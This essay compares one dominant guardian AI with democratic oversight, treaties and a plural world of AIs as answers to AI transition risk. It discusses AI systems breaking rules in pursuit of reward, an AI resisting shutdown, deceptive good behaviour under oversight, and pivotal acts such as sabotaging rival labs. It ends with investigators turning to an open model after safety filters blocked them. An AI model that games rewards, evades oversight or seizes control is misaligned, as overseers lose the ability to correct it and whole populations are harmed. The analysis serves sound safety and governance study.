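# Democratic Oversight and International Coordination as Alternatives to a Single Dominant AI

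## What is transition risk, and what would a single dominant AI do about it?

Transition risk is the chance of catastrophe or irreversible loss while the world moves to artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most cognitive work. Some writers on AI safety hold that a single AI system, or a single project that controls one, would have to take charge during that period and stop everyone else from making a fatal mistake. Others would rely on more familiar institutions, such as laws and inspectors to keep AI developers in check, treaties between states, and research programmes that several governments own together. Some of the central proposals in this dispute date from 2004 and 2005, before today's AI systems.

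### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that such a system might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

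Only a few researchers think AGI already exists. Tests do not settle the question, since Rendall and colleagues consider present assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often wrong. Expert surveys offer another rough guide. In 2023, a group of 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that the expected date has since moved closer quickly, and that many now expect AGI within a decade.

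An intelligence explosion is very fast, self-reinforcing AI progress that happens because AI does the research that improves AI. AI systems help engineers write code, run experiments and design chips, and the resulting better systems help more with the next generation. If each round takes less time than the last, progress accelerates. Rendall and colleagues think the work coding agents now do in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a century's worth of technological progress in a decade likely if developers keep scaling up and nobody agrees to slow down. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis behind this forecast, and other sceptics point out that even a brilliant idea must still go through procurement and production.

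A project that went through an intelligence explosion before its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for it to dominate the world. Some analysts doubt the lead would last, because rivals could steal the technology.

### What could go wrong on the way

People could lose control of AI. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A system can therefore do well in training and still pursue a goal its developers never intended when it meets unfamiliar situations. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Small-scale failures already happen. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them because they were pursuing reward. Their evidence includes reports from August 2026 on OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a platform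 for sharing AI models.

A failure of this kind might be irreversible with a superintelligence. The system would have reason to stop anyone from switching it off, and it could harm people without ill will by using resources they need. It is still unclear how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

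People can misuse AI even when it follows their instructions. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) worried that as technology advances, people can do more damage with less money, education and intelligence. He asked readers to picture a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training teaming up with terrorists. Other analysts fear that AI will help states or small groups invent new biological weapons.

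Rival states might go to war. A government that expects its competitor to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to strike first, and states have started preventive wars out of such fears. Nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes or missiles, so two governments may each believe that they would win. War could start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed status already raises fears of a conflict between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they think the danger would grow if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

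A few people could seize power over everyone else with an AI that works exactly as they intend. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes a superpower that builds advanced AI in secret, or takes over the work of a large private company, and combines the AI with the nuclear weapons, secret information and money it already has. A few people could also seize power through domestic politics, as Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought discussed in the European Center for Populism Studies' interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*.

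Lock-in is a situation that the people living under it can no longer change. It can result from any of the dangers above, but also from a well-meant project that succeeds. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of ancient Greeks who instruct a superintelligence to optimise for glorious deaths in battle, an order every later generation has to live with. Decisions that could be locked in during our own time include the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space. Forethought lists both among the challenges that an intelligence explosion would create faster than human institutions can comfortably handle.

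### A singleton need not be an AI

A world with one supreme authority is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

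By this definition, a singleton could be a friendly superintelligence, but it could also be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom even allowed for a moral code that is self-enforcing because its followers favor one another. A singleton may contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives may decide what it does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as ending an arms race. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that some kind of singleton would eventually form.

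Someone can therefore consistently favour a singleton and reject a single dominant AI, which is one AI system whose decisions no person, state or other AI can override. A world dictatorship and a world republic are equally unified, but they differ in who holds final authority and whether anyone can remove the holder. Voters in a world republic could dismiss a government while the republic itself stayed supreme, whereas people under a single dominant AI could dismiss it only if its goals allowed them to.

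### Three forms of rule by one AI

Goertzel proposed a guardian, the "AI Nanny", that would hold dangerous technology back while people worked out what kind of superintelligence they wanted. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, connect to surveillance systems worldwide, and control a massive contingent of robots. Its programmers would give it explicit goals and strong inhibitions against changing them or rapidly raising its own intelligence. It would have to prevent technologies that threatened its task, refrain from actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a limit Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

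Goertzel's AI Nanny would do more than its name suggests, since it would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. He thought it might be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. Turchin and colleagues, who distinguish four levels of AI Nanny, count a system that intelligent as a form of superintelligence. Their lowest level is a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own, which enforces a ban on self-improving AI. Goertzel conceded that installing an AI Nanny would take something like a world government. Either the most powerful governments would cooperate far more closely than they did when he wrote, or one party would impose the Nanny without asking the others.

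A much more ambitious design is a superintelligence that acts on humanity's idealised wishes. Yudkowsky (2004) introduced it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred wants the diamond, so a helper who knows where it is would not serve him by handing him box A. Yudkowsky extended this reasoning to all of humankind and to far harder questions. The AI would work out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act where those wishes agree.

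In this procedure, the AI models people's minds and computes the answer instead of holding a vote. It weighs how strong and how settled each wish is, so a firm preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a slight and muddled preference of 60%. It needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the young system would leave the problem pending, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

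Yudkowsky meant all this as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what humanity would want in its place, which might be a different AI, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. He was still revising the idea when he published it, and in a note in the same essay he demoted the rules on weighing wishes to possible extras. Arbital's later account advises projects to build a "Task AGI", a limited AI for relatively simple tasks, before attempting extrapolated volition, which should wait until the immediate danger has passed.

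What the limited AI would do in the meantime is the subject of Arbital's *Pivotal act*. A pivotal act is an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and in practice researchers use the term for a good event that decisively changes the odds. One example on the list is a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, preferably for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage. Here a leading project uses its AI to stop all others. (A unified world government that monitors dangerous technologies closely appears on the same page as a borderline case.)

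The means could include military force, commercial success and superhuman skill in negotiation, according to Turchin and colleagues. They also cite researcher Daniel Dewey's distinction between a proactive AI, which would fight pre-emptive wars against other AIs, and a reactive one, which would only limit the danger from AIs that others build.

Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, listed an "AI-empowered project" separately from a "sovereign AI", a superintelligence that acts independently across the globe. The distinction is useful because the people who run an AI-empowered project hold final authority for as long as the AI obeys them. Strictly speaking, such a project produces a single dominant AI only if its operators lose or give up the power to overrule the system, though people outside the project might find it hard to tell the difference.

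### Where the alternatives fit

Turchin and colleagues separate local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which deal with every AI on Earth. They sort the global solutions into four groups, mainly by how many AI systems will eventually exist.

| Group | How it is supposed to work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nobody builds AGI | International ban; UN inspection agency; closure of chip factories; slowdown |
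| One AI | The first superintelligent AI prevents all others | Takeover by the first AI; AI Nanny; "AI CERN" |
| Net of AIs | Many AIs balance and police one another | Open exchange between AI teams; two AI powers in a cold war |
| Humans inside AI | People become part of the AI system | Computer copies of human minds; neural implants; states that evolve into "AI-states" |

Agreements between states fall mostly under "no AI", where Turchin and colleagues put both an international ban and a UN agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The placement is awkward because the IAEA coexists with a nuclear industry, and a similar agency for AI could supervise development as well as forbid it. They add that an agency strong enough to succeed would in effect be a world government designed to contain AI. That would be close to what Bostrom calls a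 singleton, with people at the top. Dewey avoided the difficulty by treating international coordination as a separate class.

Joint projects, meaning AI programmes that several states own and govern, are listed under "one AI", in the same row as a superpower's bid for world domination, because the rows are based on the number of AI systems. The example is an "AI CERN", named after the physics laboratory that European states run together, which creates an AI Nanny. But the member states of a joint project could also keep the power to switch their system off. Their governing council would then hold final authority, and the AI would not rule anyone.

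The scheme has no row for democratic oversight, meaning control of AI developers, and of governments that use AI, by bodies that answer to the public and can inspect, forbid and punish. Public regulation appears mainly as a way to slow AI down, with "overregulation" listed as one such way. Democratic oversight is missing because the scheme sorts by the number of AI systems in the world, which does not determine who controls them. A parliament or a court could in principle oversee one AI, a hundred AIs, or the inspectors who enforce a ban.

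Actual proposals tend to fit more than one row of the table. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The delay belongs under "no AI" and the spread of power under "net of AIs", but the call for transparency doesn't fit any row.

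## Why would anyone trust one AI with the transition, and what speaks against it?

The case for a single dominant AI comes down to four premises:

1. Someone will build catastrophic AI unless somebody stops them.
2. Stopping them takes worldwide reach and great speed.
3. Human institutions have neither, and will not acquire them in time.
4. People can build an AI that has both and will use them well.

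If only the first three premises hold, the world is in serious trouble and a single AI would not solve the problem. Goertzel made a similar argument for his AI Nanny, but his fourth premise was more modest. He claimed that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that would predictably turn out well. He also added a value judgement, that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable. Without it, a guardian that froze technology forever would do as well as a temporary one.

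### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gave a general argument that supports the first premise. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm or are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and he put this down to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent and cannot put a ball back.

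A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. In his main example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Even if a government closed every physics department to protect the secret, somebody would leak it or scientists abroad would rediscover it, and the police could not collect all the glass. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" whom no punishment would deter from mass destruction, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

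The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its current "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. There are also many actors with the usual range of human motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

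AI could fit the hypothesis even if nobody intends destruction. Bostrom also described vulnerabilities in which powerful actors have ordinary incentives to do something ruinous, and gave a race to superintelligence as a possible real case. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival who will take greater risks. Bostrom compares this to the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. If the calculations had left a 1% chance, and settling the matter would have taken another ten years, the project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

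None of this establishes the first premise. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable, and pointed to the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. Even someone who is sure that the urn contains a black ball may doubt that it is AI. The simple urn metaphor also leaves out foresight. Bostrom conceded that the balls might have different textures, which would give people clues about the colour before they draw one. Such clues about AI have been in print for decades, so the first premise is partly a forecast that developers will ignore them or feel unable to act on them alone.

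### Worldwide reach at short notice

Bostrom considered four ways to protect a vulnerable world. He thought stopping technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe, though people can hold back particular lines of research and speed up protective ones. Changing people's motives would do little unless the change was very large. Halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might cut the risk from easily available weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take, and one might be enough. That left preventive policing and global governance, both far stronger than any that exist today.

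He illustrated the policing with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby, and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Global governance would place similar controls on states. A world body would forbid destructive uses of a technology, inspect as intrusively as necessary and perhaps keep weapons of its own. Some dangers would require both policing and global governance, since one state that refused to monitor its citizens could leave everyone exposed.

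The system would also have to exist before the danger appeared. If a blogger explained how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, the authorities would have days or hours to respond. Bostrom raised the possibility of building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but admitted that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism".

Stopping dangerous AI may require less than the second premise claims. Bostrom was describing a general ability to stop any black ball. For particular technologies he suggested narrower measures, such as background checks on laboratory staff and limiting made-to-order DNA to a small number of closely monitored firms. If catastrophic AI needs rare chips and large buildings, inspectors can look for those, and the premise is too strong. If somebody can one day build it on ordinary equipment, AI becomes more like Bostrom's hypothetical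 bomb made with glass and a battery. Goertzel expected destructive technology in general to become easier to build in this way.

Even if the second premise is strong, it doesn't support choosing an AI in particular, because any singleton could solve global coordination problems. The problems Bostrom had in mind included arms races, a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and the danger that one state or person uses a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else. He thought a singleton set up beforehand might share the gains more fairly than one imposed by the winner. A democratic world republic could in principle solve these problems and share the gains fairly.

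### Where human institutions fall short

Only the third premise turns an argument for strong government into an argument for AI. Goertzel considered regulatory agencies slow and unsophisticated, and he expected China and Russia to see a fantastic opportunity if the United States stopped developing AI. Bostrom pointed to the Cold War, when decades of effort brought only limited disarmament, even though both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them and getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. States need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, settle its terms and set up the means to carry it out. By the time the last holdout is ready to sign, an earlier supporter may no longer support it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their work for Forethought, expect hard-to-reverse decisions to arrive in rapid succession during an intelligence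 explosion, which would leave very little time to reach such agreements.

Institutions that were too weak to abolish nuclear weapons still helped to contain them. Bostrom noted that 73 years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, partly thanks to treaties, and nobody had used one in war since Nagasaki.

One of Goertzel's two routes to an AI Nanny was close cooperation between powerful governments, which he expected to become a lot easier once leaders saw the dangers. But governments that can agree to put an AI in charge of the world can presumably agree on something less drastic, such as joint limits on AI. Handing over control once may be easier than enforcing limits for decades, but a government that distrusts its rival's promise to keep a limit has even more reason to distrust software that the rival helped to write. Anyone who firmly holds the third premise is left with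 Goertzel's other route, in which one party acts without asking.

### Goertzel's lesser evil

Goertzel called his own proposal odious and compared it with government, which he also found odious but preferred to rule by armed gangs. He defended the Nanny by arguing that nobody knew how to build a superintelligence that would stay friendly while rewriting itself, that a general halt to technology was unrealistic, and that selective bans would be hard to enforce without something like a Nanny. By contrast, he thought an AI somewhat above the human level was possible within a couple of decades. He described his article as a "call to brains" and asked critics for an alternative that was less odious and still moderately realistic.

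Goertzel relied on the Nanny's built-in inhibitions and its 200-year limit to keep it in check. As a safeguard on the other conditions, he also required it to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misunderstood its goals. This matters because an AI that refuses to let anyone change its goals will also refuse to let anyone correct them. He admitted that the AI might also misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded.

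### Most of the safety problem comes first

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building such an AI would require solving almost every problem of safe AI. The conditions it must meet make this plausible. To avoid what a strong majority would oppose, the AI must predict how billions of people would judge events that have not happened, and must care about their judgments. It must keep its goals for two centuries, yet accept correction without letting its critics manipulate it. A project that could build this AI might be close to building a trustworthy superintelligence, and would then have little need for a nanny AI.

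Goertzel rejected a stronger version of the objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that stays friendly. He considers keeping goals fixed through radical self-modification a thorny philosophical problem, and a Nanny "merely" a very large and difficult piece of science and engineering. The comparison is fair, but it only shows that the Nanny is the easier of two very hard projects. The Nanny would still control the world's robots and surveillance systems.

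He also conceded that the difficulty depends on the AI's design. He saw no great obstacle if the AI has an explicit set of goals, but thought the problem might be more serious if it closely imitates the brain and its designers only weakly understand how it works. He expected AIs with explicit goals to arrive first. Instead, developers train today's systems by rewarding behaviour, and cannot simply write in a list of goals and know that the system holds them.

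His answer to the fear of corruption has the same weakness. He argued that absolute power corrupts human beings, but that an AI designed around certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. That may be right if the AI has the intended goals, but a trained system may never have had them.

Yudkowsky thinks no AI is both weak enough to be safe for that reason alone and powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes him on this in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). If Yudkowsky is right, a guardian AI has to be powerful enough to be dangerous, so its builders must solve the alignment problem before they switch it on.

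### A handover nobody can enforce

Goertzel called the AI a nanny because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. But a dominant AI is by definition one that nobody can force out, so whether it hands over control after 200 years depends entirely on its goals. The promise to leave therefore gives no protection against an AI with the wrong goals, which is when people would need it.

The promise of a temporary Nanny is also weaker than it sounds, because it would hand over to a more intelligent AI, and people might not get control back. If nobody knew how to build a good successor by then, Goertzel suggested relaunching the Nanny for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for leaving. If somebody solved the problem after only 20 years, everyone would wait another 180, which he thought would be no great hardship as long as life was pleasant. A later journal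 version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), covers both a temporary Nanny and one that would prevent the leap to superintelligence forever. Bostrom pointed out that a temporary singleton might become permanent even if it was not designed to, since surveillance and mind-control technologies could allow it to suppress every internal challenge.

The programmers might also secretly instruct the AI to obey only them. Goertzel thought they would have good reason not to, because suspicious rivals might capture and torture them for the password. His more attractive suggestion was to develop the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process. That would help with legitimacy too, but it requires a working international institution before the AI exists, and the AI's purpose was to make up for the lack of one.

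### One error and no second chance

When a state ruins its economy, other states can overtake it, its people can emigrate, and a more successful neighbour can serve as a model for reform. Bostrom observed that none of these protections would work in a bad singleton, because there is nobody outside it. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce this risk.

The objection applies to people as well as machines. Bostrom warned that a world government would be a "single point of failure", which a pernicious ideology or special interest could capture permanently. But the founders of a human institution can divide power within it. Bostrom sketched a surveillance system that would operate only with the permission of several independent parties and would show each official only the information they legitimately need. Such rules could not be enforced on an AI that nobody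 can overrule.

Even careful calculations can be wrong, so they don't make up for having only one chance. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, or between 4 and 8 allowing for uncertainty. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two main forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. The explosion destroyed much of the test equipment, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considered it lucky that the scientists got this calculation wrong rather than the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

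Goertzel's frank answer to the question of what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after launch was "Oops." He advised builders to get a feel for the AI before giving it too much power, and such trials would surely catch some errors. But they could not rule out a fatal flaw, since an AI that behaves well while people can switch it off may behave differently once they cannot.

### The dispute over pivotal acts

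Critch's main concern in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) is that an AI project can do harm before it has built anything, if others learn that it plans to dominate them. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first developer of safe AGI should use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force. Force could mean hacking competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, flooding the public with AI-written campaigns against them, or making threats. Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects carried on, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI, but he did not agree that the first developer should therefore attack the rest.

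Critch argues that the intention to carry out a pivotal act does much of the damage, even if nobody ever acts on it. A laboratory with this plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions become reluctant to work with it, and its own staff start to suspect one another of disloyalty. As people change jobs, competitors learn of the plan, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to get there first. If the laboratory does win, its staff will feel pressure to act quickly, before anyone can stop them. Governments that feared a rival's pivotal act could respond with military force as well as haste.

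Critch did not object to emergency shutdowns themselves. He wanted humanity to develop ways to destroy the hardware behind an out-of-control AI, but did not want AGI developers to plan this. He argued that, well before AGI, a company will probably have surprising capabilities it can show to neutral, influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. In the later essay, he proposed a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change. His example was an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI.

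One reader of the first essay replied that supporters of pivotal acts are far more pessimistic about persuading bodies such as the United Nations, rather than committing a fallacy, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. In a sharper comment on the second essay, Yudkowsky argued that Critch's proposal sounded less scary than his own example of a pivotal act only because it was vague. His example was burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and he said he had chosen it to be frank about how scary such acts are. He asked how the operators of the pulse devices would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused.

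Anyone who proposes international control of AI has to answer those questions, but the questions do not justify the unilateral plan. A laboratory that burned the world's GPUs would also have to deal with countries that resisted, and it would have acted without asking for anyone's consent.

### Comparing the odds of survival

The following hypothetical numbers, which nobody has measured, illustrate how safe one AI would have to be before it was the better choice.

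Suppose that under shared institutions the world runs a 2% risk of catastrophe every year for 20 years, after which the danger is over. The chance of getting through one year is 0.98, and the chance of getting through all 20 is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Suppose also that one AI would end the danger at once if it is safe, and would cause a catastrophe if it is not. On survival alone, the AI is then the better bet only if the chance that it is safe exceeds 67%. The answer moves a great deal with the yearly risk:

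| Yearly risk under shared institutions | Chance of surviving 20 years, which the AI's chance of being safe must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |

By this reasoning, someone who believes the 5% figure should accept an AI that is more likely than not to cause a catastrophe. Two people who agree on how safe the AI is can therefore disagree about whether to switch it on.

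The Cold War gives a rough sense of scale. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. Spread evenly over the 42 years from the first Soviet bomb to 1991, that is a risk of at least 1.6% a year. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was very low throughout. Since experts disagree this much about a past period, a precise figure for AI is unlikely.

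At a risk of 2% a year, the chance of survival also falls over longer periods, to 45% over 40 years and less than 2% over Goertzel's 200. Shared institutions therefore have to reduce the risk, not just hold it steady. If they halved it every five years, starting from 2%, the chance of surviving the 20 years would rise from 67% to 83%, and the AI would have to beat the higher figure.

The illustration has so far favored the AI by assuming that it starts work immediately and that nobody resists it. If the AI takes ten years to build, the world has to live through those years either way, and the AI must then beat the 82% chance of surviving the remaining ten without it. This is one reason to take seriously Forethought's argument that people cannot always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems. If the AI is ready immediately but resistance means that trying to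 install it carries a 10% chance of a catastrophic war, the required chance that the AI is safe rises from 67% to 74%.

The most serious omission is bad lock-in. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of keeping humanity alive, compared with 67% for shared institutions, but in a quarter of the futures where it succeeds, people live permanently under rules that they hate and cannot change. Its chance of producing a future that people would want is then only 60%. Shared institutions can also end in permanent tyranny. If that happened in one in twenty of the futures in which they avoided catastrophe, their chance would drop from 67% to 63%, which is still higher than the AI's. Anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction will demand even more of the AI.

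Catastrophes also differ in severity. Civilisation might recover from the death of 15% of the world's population, which is enough to count as devastation in Bostrom's sense, whereas a failed guardian could leave no survivors. Shared institutions are also easier to reverse, because people who start with a guardian cannot go back unless it lets them. If the yearly risk turns out to be nearer 10% than 2%, people who start with shared institutions can still try to build a guardian later, provided they find out in time.

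## Could many competing AI systems keep one another in check?

Some people expect many AI systems with different owners to balance one another, as rival firms, parties and states do now. They want neither a single dominant AI nor new institutions to prevent one. An AI that tried to seize power would face many others whose owners had good reason to stop it. Turchin and colleagues compare such a network to the immune system, which stops a single cancerous cell from growing without limit.

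The researcher Eric Drexler set out an earlier form of the idea, Comprehensive AI Services, in 2019. He pictured superhuman ability as a collection of services that each do a limited job, with people still taking part, instead of one agent with its own goals. Turchin and colleagues note that a more powerful AI might appear inside any system of this kind and no longer need the people, so the system would need some way to police itself.

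### The case for a plural world

Supporters of a plural world usually argue from history. Societies that spread power widely have lasted and have done the most for their members' welfare and freedom, while some of the last century's worst catastrophes happened because one person, government or group held too much power. The fear of a runaway AI, by contrast, rests largely on thought experiments, so supporters put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to hand control to one AI. They accept that there will be accidents and misuse in a plural world, as there were with the printing press and the mobile phone.

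This is a good argument against concentrated power, but a weaker one for expecting AIs to keep one another in check. The societies in question consisted of people with broadly similar abilities, and almost none of their inventions could have killed everyone. A greater variety of biological weapons, for example, would not make anyone feel safer.

A better argument is that developers could learn from mistakes. If many AIs of similar strength exist and the first turns out badly, its makers and their competitors can correct the next one. Alignment researchers in 2015 could hardly have made GPT-4 safe without having seen a system like it. Developers found methods that work reasonably well by trial and error on earlier models. Winning the race would also matter less, because a company that finished a few months late would lose customers rather than its whole future. A few badly behaved AIs would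 still be dangerous, but they could be contained, as criminals are in a mostly law-abiding society.

### Can one AI pull away from the rest?

None of this helps if one AI gets so far ahead that the others can't restrain it. Whether that happens depends partly on how long its lead is and how quickly it can improve itself.

Suppose every AI doubles its capability every T months once it starts to improve itself, and the leader starts L months before its nearest rival. The leader will then stay 2^(L/T) times as capable as that rival. With a six-month lead, the leader is 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, 4 times if it doubles every three months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. A short lead therefore matters a great deal only if the doubling time is much shorter than the lead.

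Training a successor now commonly takes three to six months, so a leader in a close race would get through only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals started. New chips and power supplies also take months or years to build. If each improvement makes the next one harder, the rivals will catch up. But an AI that could learn new skills without retraining, or improve the ordinary software around its trained network, might get through many more rounds.

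The leader must also turn its ability into power before the others catch up. Winning elections or cornering the market for chips would probably take too long. Sabotaging rival laboratories by hacking them could be much faster, so the outcome depends heavily on whether attack or defence has the advantage in cyberspace. Defenders will have capable AI too and may hold out against a slightly better attacker, but nobody knows how they would fare against a superintelligence.

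Even without a sudden victory, a small head start might grow. A larger AI can use its extra resources to gain still more, and it may avoid the office politics and poor communication that hold back large human organisations. In strategy games, weaker players deal with this problem by ganging up on the leader. Similarly, an AI that could beat any one rival might still lose to five together. This makes a lasting balance plausible, provided the rivals notice the danger early and trust one another enough to act.

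Strong security at every laboratory would make it harder for a dangerous AI to take over, but it would also stop a trustworthy AI from shutting down dangerous competitors. People who fear a single dominant AI also have a reason to race, because a leader with a close competitor has less time to take control.

### Why a balance might still go badly

AIs that cannot defeat one another may still make everyone worse off. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine three competing booking systems that make phantom reservations to secure restaurant tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing software treats the false demand as real. Every system does its job, but hundreds of people cannot get a meal while tables stand empty.

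They blame an approach to building AI that they call solipsistic because it treats the rest of the world as something that does not react. In a standard model of learning, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a will lead from situation s to situation s′ is fixed. But once developers release a system, other people and machines adapt to its policy π, the rule it uses to choose actions. The probability then becomes P_π(s′|s,a), which depends on the policy. As the system exploits a past pattern more heavily, others change their behaviour faster and destroy the pattern.

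Trivedi and colleagues argue that intelligence alone would not let an AI predict these reactions, because no past data describe a world that contains the new system, people respond to predictions about themselves, and there are far too many combinations to model. They add that even a perfect prediction would not give people a chance to contest a decision. This last objection applies fully to a truly dominant AI, but the argument about prediction has less force there because such an AI could restrict what everyone else does.

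Their article also addresses the objection that one well-aligned AI would be easier to make safe than a poorly understood group of AIs. They consider the comparison unfair, since the single AI would also have to act among people, institutions and other software, and there would be no backup if its goals were slightly wrong. They concede that having many AIs doesn't guarantee safety either.

Competition can produce cooperation on its own when the same parties meet repeatedly, recognise one another, and can punish cheating before too much damage builds up. But AI systems often deal with one another anonymously or through intermediaries, and an owner can retrain a system or hide behind a shell company. Trivedi and colleagues cite an experiment in which competition between groups led language models to cooperate, but the experimenters used a repeated game with identifiable partners and fixed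 rules, conditions that real markets for AI may lack.

They answer critics who would wait for evidence of real harm by pointing to recommendation systems that increase political polarisation and to the "Flash Crash", a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading played a part. They fear that by the time the harm is undeniable, people will depend too heavily on the technology to change it. These examples are far smaller than the catastrophes that worry supporters of a single AI, but they show that programs can collectively cause harm even when none of them malfunctions.

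### One attack may be enough

A network of AIs may have to stop every attempt to cause a catastrophe, because a single success could be enough. Suppose it stops 99.9% of attempts. If there are 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that it stops them all is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Turchin and colleagues raise this problem with the example of an AI that makes a dangerous virus before the others can react. They answer that many AIs watching one another could probably prevent such an act or contain its results.

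More AI projects also mean more chances that one of them neglects safety. Turchin and colleagues cite work by Bostrom and others that found risk falls as the number of competing teams falls. A balance of power requires several strong teams, so it conflicts with the aim of reducing this risk.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the defenders some support. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. If the world had only one AI provider, they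 would have had no other provider's model to switch to.
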